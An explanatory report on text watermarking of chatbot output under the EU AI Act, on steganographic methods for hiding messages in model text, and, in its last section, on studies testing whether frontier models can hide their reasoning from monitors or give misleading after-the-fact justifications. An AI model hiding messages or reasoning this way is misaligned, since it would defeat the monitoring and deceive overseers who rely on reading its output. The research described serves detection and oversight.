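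New systems had to mark their output from 2 August 2026. Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that an amendment to the Act gave systems already on the European market until 2 December. Anthropic was adding the watermark to its older models during those four months, and OpenAI announced textGrain halfway through that period. The Code's next deadline is February 2027, for interoperable detection, which would let someone check a text without knowing which company's model wrote it.

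The Code also has a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Kalina Bontcheva, a University of Sheffield professor who co-chaired the drafting, told the news site Euractiv that marking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). A short text contains few choices, so a company could make its mark reliably detectable only by making the key influence each choice much more strongly, which would affect the writing. A distortion-free watermark avoids that effect and is no worse for a short answer than for a long one, but it would not be reliably detectable in so short a text.

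Anthropic marks some text that the EU AI Act doesn't require it to mark. The Act exempts AI systems that only proofread a person's text, but Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's watermark can end up in such text too. After light proofreading, the watermark may be too faint to detect. The Act has separate rules for visible labels, and Stan notes that a publisher can sometimes print an article written entirely by AI without one.

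### What the detectors catch

OpenAI reports that textGrain's detector, set to a target false positive rate of 1%, found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. At 200 tokens, the length of the Code's threshold, the detector therefore misses about one marked passage in five, even in a subject that gives the model plenty of freedom in word choice. Detection rates were "substantially lower" in mathematics.

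The improvement from 80% to 95% is a little smaller than simple theory predicts. If scores follow a bell curve, a 1% false positive rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. The detector will catch 80% of marked passages if their average score is about 3.17 standard deviations above the unmarked average. This gap grows with the square root of the length, so at 400 tokens it should be about 4.5, and the detector should catch 98%. The shortfall would make sense if some passages give the model less freedom than others. A page of standard definitions might still be hard to detect at 400 tokens, while a free discussion of childhood might be easy at 100.

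Research on watermarks has often reported detection from much shorter texts. Hamamoto cites a benchmark from Berkeley in which red-green watermarks needed about 50 to 60 tokens. Those watermarks gain strength by distorting the model's probabilities, which the chatbot companies want to avoid. Today's chatbots may also be harder to mark than the models in older experiments. In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2025) note that entropy can be quite limited in models further trained to follow instructions and give answers people rate highly, which makes their text difficult to detect from the watermark alone. Both researchers work at Google DeepMind, which developed SynthID-Text, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

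Editing weakens the signal quickly. Hamamoto repeats a press report that detection in OpenAI's tests fell from about 92% to about 66% when 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms. Rijo reports a detection rate of 17% after 25% of the words were changed. These rates depend on the length and subject of the passages, so they don't apply to edited ChatGPT text in general. The starting rate of 92% would fit psychology passages of 200 to 400 tokens.

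Changing a token can also change the numbers of the tokens after it, because their windows include it. If the window is the two preceding tokens, a token is sure to keep its original number only when it and those two are all unchanged. If an editor changes a tenth of the tokens at random, 0.9³ or 73% of the numbers survive. If the editor changes a quarter, 42% do. A detector that caught 92% of the unedited passages would then catch about 65% after the lighter edit and 23% after the heavier one. OpenAI's reported figures of 66% and 17% are close to these, so a short window could account for most of the drop if both figures come from the same test. A longer window would make the drop steeper.

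Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely. That is compatible with OpenAI's results, since a mark can survive in most of a passage and still be too faint to detect. A complete rewrite removes it, and translation by another program can too, since hardly any of the original word choices remain. A translation by Claude carries a new watermark, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word of the translation.

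Anthropic doesn't give a detection rate for Claude in its announcement or on its help page. OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text. Meta found that the two methods detected the same share of marked answers under ordinary sampling. Claude's detection rates may therefore be similar to ChatGPT's, but Anthropic uses its own version of SynthID-Text, and its models may leave more or less choice of words than the ones Meta and OpenAI tested.

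### Who can use a detector

OpenAI lets researchers and expert organizations apply to use its detector and decides case by case. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and reveals nothing about the user or the conversation. Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Access is open to requests from regulators, law enforcement, news organizations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations, EU civil society groups, and some businesses that have to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access but has given no date for a public tool.

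Both companies are much more open about other kinds of content. Anyone can use Anthropic's free checker to see whether a file carries a signed note from Claude. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that checks images and, since July, audio. The image check looks for both a signed note and an invisible SynthID watermark, so a company can evidently let the public test for a hidden mark without revealing its key.

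OpenAI treats text differently because text watermarks can produce false positives. Signed notes don't have this problem, since a valid signature doesn't occur by accident. OpenAI warned in 2024 that even a low false positive rate would add up to many errors across a large volume of text. At a rate of 1%, a university that checked 20,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 200.

Because of this caution, the law has only partly achieved its purpose. On 2 December 2026, the day the transition period ended, EUobserver, a news site that covers the EU, reported that AI companies were still struggling to let the public check text. Aaronson told the site he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

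Even if detectors were public, people wouldn't know which one to use. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that all run the same open model, such as DeepSeek, and each mark its output with a different key. Someone who found a suspicious post would have to submit it to a hundred detectors. The Code's February 2027 deadline is meant to address this problem. One solution would be a shared service that passes each text to every company's detector.

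Such a service would need stricter detectors. If each of the hundred has a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, a human-written text has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. Bringing the overall rate back to 1% would require a rate of about 0.01% for each detector, which raises the threshold from 2.33 to about 3.7 standard deviations. Under the same bell-curve assumption, OpenAI's detection rate for 200-token psychology passages would drop from 80% to about 30%, and passages would have to be roughly twice as long to get back to 80%. A service that covered only the largest chatbots would need fewer detectors, so its detection rate would fall much less.

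### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

Anthropic first disclosed its watermark in an update to its help pages, and many users objected. Some cancelled their subscriptions, according to Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency*, an article from Monash University in Australia. Some feared that if a watermark was detected, others would assume Claude had done all the work. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, points out that English has roughly four non-native speakers for every native speaker, and many of those non-native speakers write in English at work. Google already appeared to be doing something similar with Gemini, according to Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026).

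John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, raised a different objection in August 2026, arguing that choosing words by a secret key adulterates writing. His argument has some force, because "grey" and "overcast" may be interchangeable to most readers, but a careful writer would choose between them for their sound or exact meaning, and a key is unrelated to either.

Anthropic replies that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness. Without it, an ordinary random number would have decided between "grey" and "overcast", and that number has no connection with sound or meaning either. The reply is convincing for a single answer from a distortion-free method, because every word keeps its probability. In that case, the objection to a key choosing words applies equally to ordinary sampling.

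The reply is less convincing when a novelist asks for ten versions of an opening line, because the company can keep the versions varied only by accepting a watermark that is harder to detect.

In the largest test of quality, Google DeepMind used a watermarked model for part of Gemini's live traffic and compared its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with the ordinary model's, across almost 20 million responses. Hamamoto reports a 0.01% difference in the thumbs-up rate and a 0.57% increase in response time, and Anthropic describes the differences in ratings as not statistically significant. In a separate controlled study, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality.

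With so many responses, Google should have noticed any drop in general satisfaction, but ratings are a crude measure of prose. Users are unlikely to give a helpful answer a thumbs-down for a dull adjective. The side-by-side study is better evidence, and Meta's 6,000 comparisons with TextSeal had the same result. Anthropic says its own tests found no effect on Claude's content, creativity or readability, but it gives no figures. All of this evidence comes from companies that developed or use a watermark, though it agrees with the mathematical prediction that readers of a single answer should notice nothing.

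Ratings might also miss changes in a model's behaviour that have little to do with style. *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026) reports research suggesting that a watermark can affect how consistently a model follows its safety rules.

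## Can a whole message be hidden, and can the hiding be perfect?

Someone who controls the sampling software can hide a whole message in a model's text and leave the text statistically identical to the model's ordinary writing. With a modern chatbot, the message must be much shorter than the text. Most methods also fail if a single word changes on the way to the receiver.

### From a mark to a message

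A watermark uses a key to settle the model's free choices, and detecting it shows only that someone used the key. To send a message, the sender uses the message to settle those choices instead. The sender first encrypts it so that its bits look like coin tosses. Unencrypted English text would leave a pattern, with every eighth choice going the same way, because each letter begins with a 0 in the usual eight-bit code. The software then uses the encrypted bits to choose words. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, it writes "grey" for a 0 and "overcast" for a 1. A receiver with the same model, prompt and key can work out the same two options, recover each bit from the word used, and then decrypt the message.

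Few choices are so even. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) handles uneven ones with a technique from data compression. The software treats the message as a single number, so the four bits 1011 become 11 on a line from 0 to 16. Each possible next token gets a stretch of the line in proportion to its probability. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50%, "grey" gets 0 to 8 and "overcast" gets 8 to 16. The software writes "overcast", because its stretch contains 11, and then divides that stretch among the candidates for the following token. If "with" has a probability of 75%, it gets 8 to 14, and the software writes "with". The stretches shrink until only one whole number fits, and the receiver, who can calculate the same stretches, recovers 11. A token with probability p conveys log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 for "overcast"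 and about 0.4 for "with".

This simple version has two faults. Near the end, few whole numbers remain. If three are left and two words are equally likely, one word gets two of the numbers and appears two-thirds of the time instead of half. The same number also decides every word, and reusing randomness this way can leave detectable traces.

Yan and Murawaki fix both faults by adding a rotation. Before choosing each token, the software uses the key to generate a new pseudorandom amount and slides the number that far along the current stretch, wrapping around to the start if it passes the end. The number is then equally likely to be anywhere in the stretch, so the software picks a token with a probability of 30% exactly 30% of the time. The receiver works out the final stretch from the finished text, then undoes the slides in reverse order. The first slide already disguises the number, so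 the message needs no separate encryption.

### Perfect and computational security

Christian Cachin gave the strictest definition of secure steganography in 1998. Let P(x) be the probability of a text x when the model writes normally, and Q(x) its probability when the text contains a hidden message. Cachin's measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

D = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

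The divergence is zero only if P and Q give every possible text the same probability. The hiding is then perfectly secure, and even a warden with unlimited computing power can't tell from a text whether it hides a message.

A careless method falls well short of this. Suppose one hidden bit decides between "Caesar", which the model gives a 95% probability, and an alternative with 5%. Each word now appears half the time, and the divergence is 0.71 bits. This is the average evidence of innocence that a warden gets from each such choice in an ordinary letter. After 20 such choices, the odds in favour of innocence are about 20,000 to one, so letters with hidden messages soon stand out.

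Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proposed a weaker definition in 2002, based on the same kind of guessing game that defines a pseudorandom function. A tester receives either ordinary text or text with a hidden message and has to guess which. The method is computationally secure if, for every tester with a realistic amount of computing time,

|Pr(guesses "hidden" when there is a message) − Pr(guesses "hidden" when there is none)|

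is negligible, meaning that it shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer. The tester knows everything except the key, and may even choose the message.

Practical systems meet only the weaker definition because their keys are short. A 128-bit key can generate millions of pseudorandom numbers, but a tester with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ keys and see which one fits. Perfect security would require the sender and receiver to share a supply of truly random numbers as long as everything they will ever send, and to use each number only once. Yan and Murawaki's proof that their rotation has zero divergence assumes truly random slides. If a short key generates the slides, the security is computational.

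Both definitions compare the text with the model's own writing, but a warden may expect something else. A prisoner who normally writes short, misspelled letters would attract attention with a fluent one, however well its message was hidden. Norelli and Bronstein offer no formal security proof for their method, partly because such proofs assume that someone can measure exactly how plausible any text is. Their objection is good when the cover text is supposed to be written by a human, but it is much weaker for a chatbot's answers, because the reader expects the model's writing and the model's probabilities define what is normal.

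### Minimum entropy coupling

In 2023 Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that every perfectly secure method amounts to filling in a table with one row for each message and one column for each text. Each row adds up to the probability of its message, and each column adds up to the probability that the model gives its text. The sender picks a text at random from the message's row, in proportion to the entries. Because the column totals match the model's probabilities, every text appears exactly as often as it would without hidden messages. Mathematicians call such a table a coupling. The table of blocks and columns in OpenAI's textGrain is also a coupling.

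Many tables satisfy these conditions, and most are useless. Suppose the message is a single random bit and the next word is "grey" half the time, and "overcast" or "windy" a quarter of the time each. This table works perfectly:

| | "grey" | "overcast" | "windy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Message 1 | 0% | 25% | 25% |

The receiver who sees "windy" knows that the message is 1. A table with 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% in both rows has the same totals, but the word then reveals nothing about the message. The information that the receiver gets is

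H(message) + H(word) − H(table)

where H is the entropy. The first two terms are fixed at 1 bit and 1.5 bits. The entries of the good table have an entropy of 1.5 bits, so the receiver learns 1 bit. Those of the useless table have 2.5 bits, so the receiver learns nothing. The best table is therefore the one with the lowest entropy, the minimum entropy coupling. This is the second part of what Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved: finding the most efficient perfectly secure method is the same problem as finding that table.

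The table for a 128-bit message would have 2¹²⁸ rows, too many to write out. Their method, iMEC, instead works token by token, with each token giving the receiver more information about the message until the receiver can determine it. It preserves the model's probabilities exactly, but Yan and Murawaki note that it sometimes gets bits wrong and is slow with a large vocabulary. In their tests on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, it used about 71% of the available entropy and hid 27 bits per second.

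### Testers who can ask again

A chatbot company's customers can probe for hidden messages more thoroughly than the warden in Simmons's prison could. Any customer can ask the same question a thousand times and use earlier answers to choose each new question. If the company used Aaronson's rule with a single key, a customer could expose the rule by asking for the same poem twice.

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) proves that a watermark can withstand this kind of questioning, whatever the model. The tester may send the system any prompts, in any order, and freely use the unmarked model for comparison. With a realistic amount of computing time, the tester can do only negligibly better than chance at guessing whether the system adds a watermark. The watermark therefore can't noticeably harm the writing, since the tester could use any drop in quality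 as a clue. The chance of a false positive is also negligible.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

The scheme writes each token as a string of 0s and 1s, which takes 17 digits for GPT-4's 100,277 tokens, and chooses one digit at a time. The key supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the software writes a 1 if that number is no greater than the model's probability of a 1. This preserves the model's probabilities as long as the key never supplies the same number twice, so the software must feed a different label into the pseudorandom function, along with the key, for each answer. The label could be a running count of answers, but then the company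 would have to keep the count and the detector would have to try every value. If the label were random, the detector would need to know it, and the company can't simply print it in the text.

Christ and colleagues use the opening of the answer as its label. The software begins by sampling normally, without the key. For each choice, it adds log₂(1/p) to a running total, where p is the probability of what it chose. When the total reaches a set level, say 128 bits, the words so far become the label, and the key determines every later choice. An opening that reaches 128 bits has a probability of at most 1 in 2¹²⁸, so even among a trillion answers, the chance that any two share a label is less than one in 600 trillion. The text doesn't mark where the opening ends, so the detector tries every possible place.

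Answers with fewer than 128 bits of choice get no watermark. Christ and colleagues prove that every undetectable scheme must make a similar exception. There are at most 2ᵗ answers with at most t bits of choice, so when t is small, a tester can repeat a question often enough to count how frequently each one appears. At 10 bits there are at most about 1,000 such answers, and tens of thousands of repetitions would expose a watermark. At 128 bits, a tester could never repeat the question enough times.

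The software has to measure how much choice the model had in writing the actual answer, because the average over all answers can be misleading. For example, a model might reply "OK" 99 times in 100 and otherwise write 10,000 random 0s and 1s. Its average entropy is about 100 bits, but nearly all its answers leave no room for a mark.

This waiting also removes the need for Hopper and colleagues' requirement that no continuation have a probability above one half. They needed that limit because their sender could draw samples but not see the probabilities. A company's sampling software has access to them, so it can calculate when there has been enough choice to begin hiding the message.

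The theorem's guarantee that the mark stays hidden is much stronger than its guarantee that the detector will find it. The published detector reports a watermark when the surplus in the score exceeds λ√L, where λ is 128, as before, and L is the text's length in binary digits. With one bit of entropy and 17 binary digits per token, a marked text would need about 580,000 tokens to reach that threshold. A practical detector would use a far lower threshold and accept some false positives. Lowering the threshold wouldn't make the mark any easier to notice without the key.

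### Zamir's payload scheme

A watermark like this can carry a message if the sender uses several keys. With two keys, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1, and the receiver tests which of them produces a high score. This quickly becomes impractical as messages get longer, because a 40-bit message would need about a trillion keys and the receiver would have to try them all.

In *Excuse me, sir?*, Zamir (2024) instead sends the message one bit at a time. The sender feeds each bit into the pseudorandom function along with the key, so a 0 and a 1 lead to different random numbers. As the text goes on, the receiver calculates a score for 0 and a score for 1, and the first to pass a threshold gives the bit. The sender can run the same calculation while writing, so both sides agree on where one bit ends and the next begins.

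With a high threshold, the right score nearly always passes first but each bit takes a lot of text, while a low threshold sometimes lets the wrong score pass first. Zamir chooses a low threshold and adds a third symbol that works like a backspace key. The sender can see which symbol the receiver will read, so it can delete a mistake at once.

In Zamir's example, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, writes an anonymous email asking a professor for an easier exam. The email takes about 150 words to hide the user's initials, "OZ", which are encoded as ten bits. The receiver reads 18 symbols, of which four are wrong and four are backspaces that delete them, leaving the ten bits.

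Zamir measured the capacity on GPT-2, with 100 runs at each length. It grew steadily with length, from an average of 4.19 bits in 20 tokens to 17.87 bits in 100. These figures are for a version that is undetectable only for a single answer. The full version stays undetectable across repeated questions, but it first has to generate an opening that serves as the label, then a stretch of plain watermark that lets the receiver find where the opening ends.

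In Yan and Murawaki's tests, GPT-2 had about 5.9 bits of entropy per token, or nearly 600 bits per 100 tokens, so the 18 bits hidden by Zamir's scheme use only roughly 3% of the capacity. But the receiver needs only the key and the text, whereas range coding also requires the model and the prompt, which someone who finds a suspicious essay will not have. Zamir didn't try to optimize the scheme and expects that others could improve the rate considerably.

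A company could use this method to hide the user's name, the time or the prompt in every answer. Zamir also points out that a model running on a computer with no internet connection could leak information this way if someone with the key later reads the answers. In both cases the sampling software hides the information, and the model only supplies probabilities.

### How much fits in 200 tokens

Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and each token is equally likely to be either of two words. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible answers, and each hidden message needs at least one answer of its own, so the answer can hold at most 200 bits. At the usual eight bits per character, that is 25 characters, the length of "Meet me at the north gate".

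Compression allows a much longer hidden message, because English is predictable and a good compression program needs only about one bit per character. So 200 bits might hold 200 characters, or about 35 words, compared with about 150 words in the answer itself.

Norelli and Bronstein's method, Calgacus, hides a text in another text with the same number of tokens. It can do this without exceeding this limit because the hidden text is predictable too. In Yan and Murawaki's tests, Llama 2 had about 3.5 bits of entropy per token when it continued passages from web pages. If the hidden text is about as predictable as that, 200 tokens of it contain roughly 700 bits of information, which is about what a 200-token cover text from the same model can hold.

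Calgacus hides a message without calculating any bits. The sender runs the secret text through a language model and records where each token ranked among the model's predictions. The accusation against Caesar begins "The current government has repeatedly failed", and those tokens ranked 1st, 69th, 77th, 1st, 40th and 3rd. The sender then gives the model a secret prompt about roast boar and, at each step, picks the token with the same rank. This produces "How lovely served with sweet roasted". A receiver who knows the prompt can recover the ranks from the recipe and use them to regenerate the accusation.

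The method works only if the secret text is easy to predict, because most ranks are then low and the cover text stays fluent. Norelli and Bronstein also tried to hide a random string of 32 letters and digits, and the cover text, a recipe, began "The recipe written from deep cooks souls pocket magazine pages". Encrypting the message first would also make it unpredictable, so the secrecy depends entirely on the prompt. An adversary might guess a natural-sounding prompt, but adding a short random string to it prevents that.

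The hiding isn't perfect, because the cover texts are less probable on average than the texts they hide. Norelli and Bronstein's method ranks each token of the hidden text by its probability under the model, then builds the cover text from tokens with the same ranks, however predictable the next word should be. In an article from *The Economist*, only about 40% of the tokens ranked first. So when a cover text for that article reaches "Gaius Julius", the method picks the top-ranked word only about 40% of the time, even though the next word should nearly always be "Caesar".

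The cover texts can still pass for real writing. Norelli and Bronstein cut 1,000 Reddit posts to 85 tokens each, then chose three and generated 100 cover texts to hide each one. Measured with Llama 3, a later Meta model, the cover texts were all about as plausible as some of the real posts. That is enough to fool a casual human reader, but far from zero divergence.

### What breaks in practice

Range coding and Calgacus require the receiver to reproduce the model's calculations. The same model can give slightly different probabilities on a different graphics card, because the cards round numbers differently. In Calgacus this matters only when two tokens are almost tied and a small difference can swap their ranks. Range coding is far more sensitive, because an error in the seventh decimal place of the first probability moves the boundaries on the line by one part in ten million. The receiver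 will then probably recover only about the first 23 bits of a 128-bit message. Yan and Murawaki had to use high-precision arithmetic to avoid errors even when both sides ran the same software.

Tokenization can also make decoding fail. The sender's software might write "overcast" as two tokens, "over" and "cast". The receiver's software sees only the finished word and may read it as one token, and then every later calculation will be wrong. The sender can check that the message decodes correctly and start again if it doesn't. But then some texts never appear, so the hiding is no longer quite perfect.

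Edits are worse, because changing one word changes the model's probabilities for everything after it. Zamir's scheme doesn't use the probabilities for decoding, but it numbers the positions in the text, and an added word shifts all the later ones. The sender can't correct edits with the backspace symbol, because they happen after the text is written. Zamir suggests restarting the scheme every so often, so that the receiver could recover the payload from any long enough unedited stretch. Zamir's paper leaves open how much editing an undetectable scheme can survive.

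With range coding, the text may also stop in the middle of a sentence once the whole message is in it. Yan and Murawaki's security proof compares texts of the same length, so it doesn't cover this clue. The sender can avoid the problem by letting the model keep writing until it reaches a natural end.

### Capacity and speed in 2026

The low entropy that makes chatbots' text hard to watermark also leaves less room for hidden messages. Researchers tested many of these methods on older models, whose text had much more room. Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, designed a method for low-entropy models.

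Their sender and receiver keep a list of up to about a million candidate messages. At every step, the key assigns each candidate a token, drawn at random from the model's probabilities. The sender writes the token assigned to the true message, and the receiver crosses out every candidate assigned a different token. A token with a probability of 90% eliminates only about a tenth of the list, but no information is wasted. When the list gets too short, both sides replace each remaining candidate with two longer ones, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. At the end, a 20-bit suffix that both sides derive from the key identifies the true message.

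Pang and Bai put the risk of a decoding error at about one in a million and saw no errors in 1,000 samples. But that figure is a bound for each wrong candidate, and the final list may contain a million of them. A cautious user would choose a 40-bit suffix to reduce the risk for the whole list to about one in a million.

Both of the 2026 methods use nearly all the available entropy, so the model determines how much they can hide:

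| Method | Model and task | Hidden bits per token | Hidden bits in 200 tokens | Hidden bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Murawaki | GPT-2, continuing web text | 5.93 | 1,186 | 1,555 |
| Yan and Murawaki | OPT-1.3b, continuing web text | 4.70 | 940 | 750 |
| Yan and Murawaki | Llama 2, continuing web text | 3.57 | 714 | 146 |
| Pang and Bai | Qwen2, answering users' requests | 1.60 | 319 | 31 |
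| Pang and Bai | Mistral, answering users' requests | 0.79 | 159 | 15 |
| Pang and Bai | Llama 3, answering users' requests | 0.67 | 135 | 13 |

The two teams used different hardware, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. Hiding the message takes little time with either method. Pang and Bai's method needed about a twentieth of a second per token, the same as ordinary sampling, mostly to run the model. On Llama 2, a 2025 method called SparSamp was faster than Yan and Murawaki's, hiding 326 bits per second, though it used slightly less of the entropy.

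Even the slowest of these speeds is enough for a short note. At Llama 3's rate, a compressed message of 200 characters needs about 300 tokens, which take around 16 seconds to generate. But a long document in ordinary prose, with 3.5 bits of information per token, would need a cover text about five times its own length. Calgacus keeps the lengths equal by giving up perfect hiding. The low entropy also hampers Christ and colleagues' construction. At 0.67 bits per token, the opening alone would take about 190 tokens, so many chatbot answers would end before the key was used.

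The 2026 methods require both the sender and the receiver to have the full list of token probabilities. A company has this for its own model, and so does anyone who runs an open model. Someone who uses a closed chatbot through its app sees only the finished text, so they can't hide or read a message this way.

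## Can a model hide its own reasoning in readable text?

The keyed methods for hiding a whole message run in the sampling software, which the model doesn't control, so to hide its own reasoning, a model would have to use the same calculation that produces its ordinary text. In tests from 2026, some frontier models could hide a short message that researchers gave them, but hardly any could reason in hidden form. The clearest exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on a task with many arbitrary choices.

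### Why reasoning is harder to hide than a message

A language model generates each token by running the text through a fixed number of layers, a process called a forward pass. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B has 94 layers. A long calculation in which each step depends on the previous one won't fit into a single pass, so the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back in later passes.

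Suppose a model has to add 4, 9 and 7 in secret while it answers a question about the weather in Spain. After the first addition, it must write a remark about the weather that also stands for 13. Then it must recognize the 13 in that remark, add 7, and write another remark that stands for 20. If someone had given it the numbers 13 and 20 to hide, it would only have needed to come up with the two remarks.

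Schulz and colleagues suspect that the task is difficult because the model must decode the last hidden value, calculate the next one, encode it, and continue the visible text, all in one forward pass. They didn't design their experiments to test this hypothesis. The GPT-3.5 model that Roger and Greenblatt trained to open with one of 18 stock sentences had an easier task, because it hid only one value and never had to use one hidden value to calculate the next.

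A model might learn to disguise its reasoning without anyone intending it, because training that penalizes the content of its visible reasoning can have that effect.

### Look-alikes

Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and mentions that a professor favours answer B. The model may choose B for that reason and then write a derivation that never mentions the professor. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, calls such after-the-fact justifications "gaslighting". The derivation misrepresents how the model reached its answer, but it has no hidden meaning to decode, so rewording it would lose nothing important. Paraphrasing encoded reasoning, however, might destroy it, because the calculation depends on the words themselves.

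Models often give untrue explanations of their reasoning. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. It does make the weaker claim that if the reasoning text doesn't legibly mention something, the text probably isn't helping the model to think about it. Mythos Preview did just as well on mathematics problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning text with a paraphrase, which suggests that it wasn't using the original wording as a code, at least in mathematics.

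Strange wording is weak evidence of encoded reasoning. The odd passage from o3's chain of thought could be shorthand, much as a doctor's notes can confuse a patient without hiding anything. An obvious cipher doesn't count as hiding reasoning in readable text either, because it isn't disguised as ordinary writing.

A model can also do useful work that leaves no trace in its words. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, had 13 models answer arithmetic questions without writing any reasoning. In some runs they put filler between the question and the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every question, so it held no information about any of them, but it gave the model more room to calculate before answering. Some models did much better with it:

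| Model | Multi-step arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Four-digit multiplication, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 57% | 72% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 62% | 96% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 40% | 61% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 33% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 12% | 13% | 42% | 39% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on the arithmetic, but that figure is less reliable because the researchers couldn't insert the filler into its answers themselves.

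Baherwani and colleagues also gave the models a rule to follow silently, which was to reply "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's success on those cases from 33.5% to 44.5% without hurting its multiplication on the other questions. This rule is very easy, because a product is odd only when both numbers end in an odd digit. Filler gave Opus 4.5 no significant help on two harder rules.

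The models may not be using the filler to work on the question. In one test on Qwen3-235B, the benefit remained even when the researchers prevented the filler positions from drawing on anything before them. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview gets some benefit from filler, but only for work it can do in parallel. Filler can't store the result of one step for use in the next, so it is a poor substitute for a chain of thought.

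Developers have a commercial reason to encourage this kind of unwritten calculation, because short answers are cheaper to produce. Such calculation could become a serious problem for anyone who monitors models by reading what they write. But a row of numbers that is the same for every question contains no message for a key to decode.

### What frontier models can do when asked

Karpov's study, first posted in February 2026, distinguishes the ability to hide information from the ability to reason while doing so. To test the first, the study gave 34 models a short sequence of numbers to hide in the answer to an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast. The hiding method was an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences encode the message.

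Most models did badly. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, hiding 92% of the numbers correctly when the sequence had four digits in total, 79% when it had eight, 29% when it had 16 and 12% when it had 50. It made no mistakes on sequences of eight single digits, but these needed little tracking because the numbers were evenly spaced. If they count upwards, the sequence can only be 0 to 7, 1 to 8 or 2 to 9.

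Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the warden, was given the question and answer but not the method, and it missed about 99% of Opus 4.5's hidden single-digit sequences. Models also seem to be getting better at hiding numbers. Averaged over all lengths, accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5, although newer GPT models scored lower than GPT-4.1, partly because they refused more often.

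Only five models took the harder test: GPT-5.4, its smaller version GPT-5.4-mini, and the Claude models Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Each had to solve a problem in secret while answering an unrelated question. The problems were multi-step arithmetic, long additions, equations and mazes. Karpov adjusted the difficulty for each model and kept only problems that the model could solve with a visible chain of thought but not by answering immediately. Hidden reasoning would help with these problems, if the model could do it.

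An attempt counted as a success only if the model answered correctly, the warden missed the hidden reasoning, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered at once and when it first wrote 400 full stops as filler. The filler test rules out the possibility that the model simply benefited from producing more text.

The success rate was never above 11% for any model on any kind of problem, and in most cases it was zero. Models that solved more than a few of the hidden problems got caught, and those that escaped notice mostly did so by not solving them. Karpov also compared the two methods directly, counting the problems that a model solved in one way but not the other:

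| Model | Solved only with hidden reasoning | Solved only with full stops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

No model did better with hidden reasoning than with full stops, so the models were probably not reasoning through the hidden text at all. Karpov goes further and concludes that full stops worked better for every model. That is clearly true of the Claude models, but 11 against 14 is close to a tie.

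These results show what models do when someone asks them to hide their reasoning, and some models refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 returned empty answers in a preliminary test, so Karpov left it out. The study also excludes Gemini models because Karpov couldn't reliably turn off their internal reasoning. The reasoning test used only one hiding method. Training might also produce abilities that models don't show when asked.

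### How much training it takes

Schulz and colleagues addressed that last gap in September 2026 by comparing three tasks. In the first, a model hides given numbers in an innocent answer. In the second, it reasons in a code that looks like gibberish, with no attempt at disguise. In the third, it combines the two, which is what this report means by encoded reasoning. The experiments show that a model that has mastered the first two tasks usually hasn't mastered the third.

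One of the hidden problems was a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and the model must follow it through a series of moves. A model can work out some simpler problems, such as a running total, in parallel without writing anything down. If a standard conjecture in computer science is true, a model with a fixed number of layers can't do this for a long enough shell game, so it has to write down where the ball is. The researchers turned off the chain of thought and had the model hide the ball's positions in its answer, because current models have limited control over what they write in a chain of thought. A second model, GPT-5-mini, rated how suspicious each answer looked.

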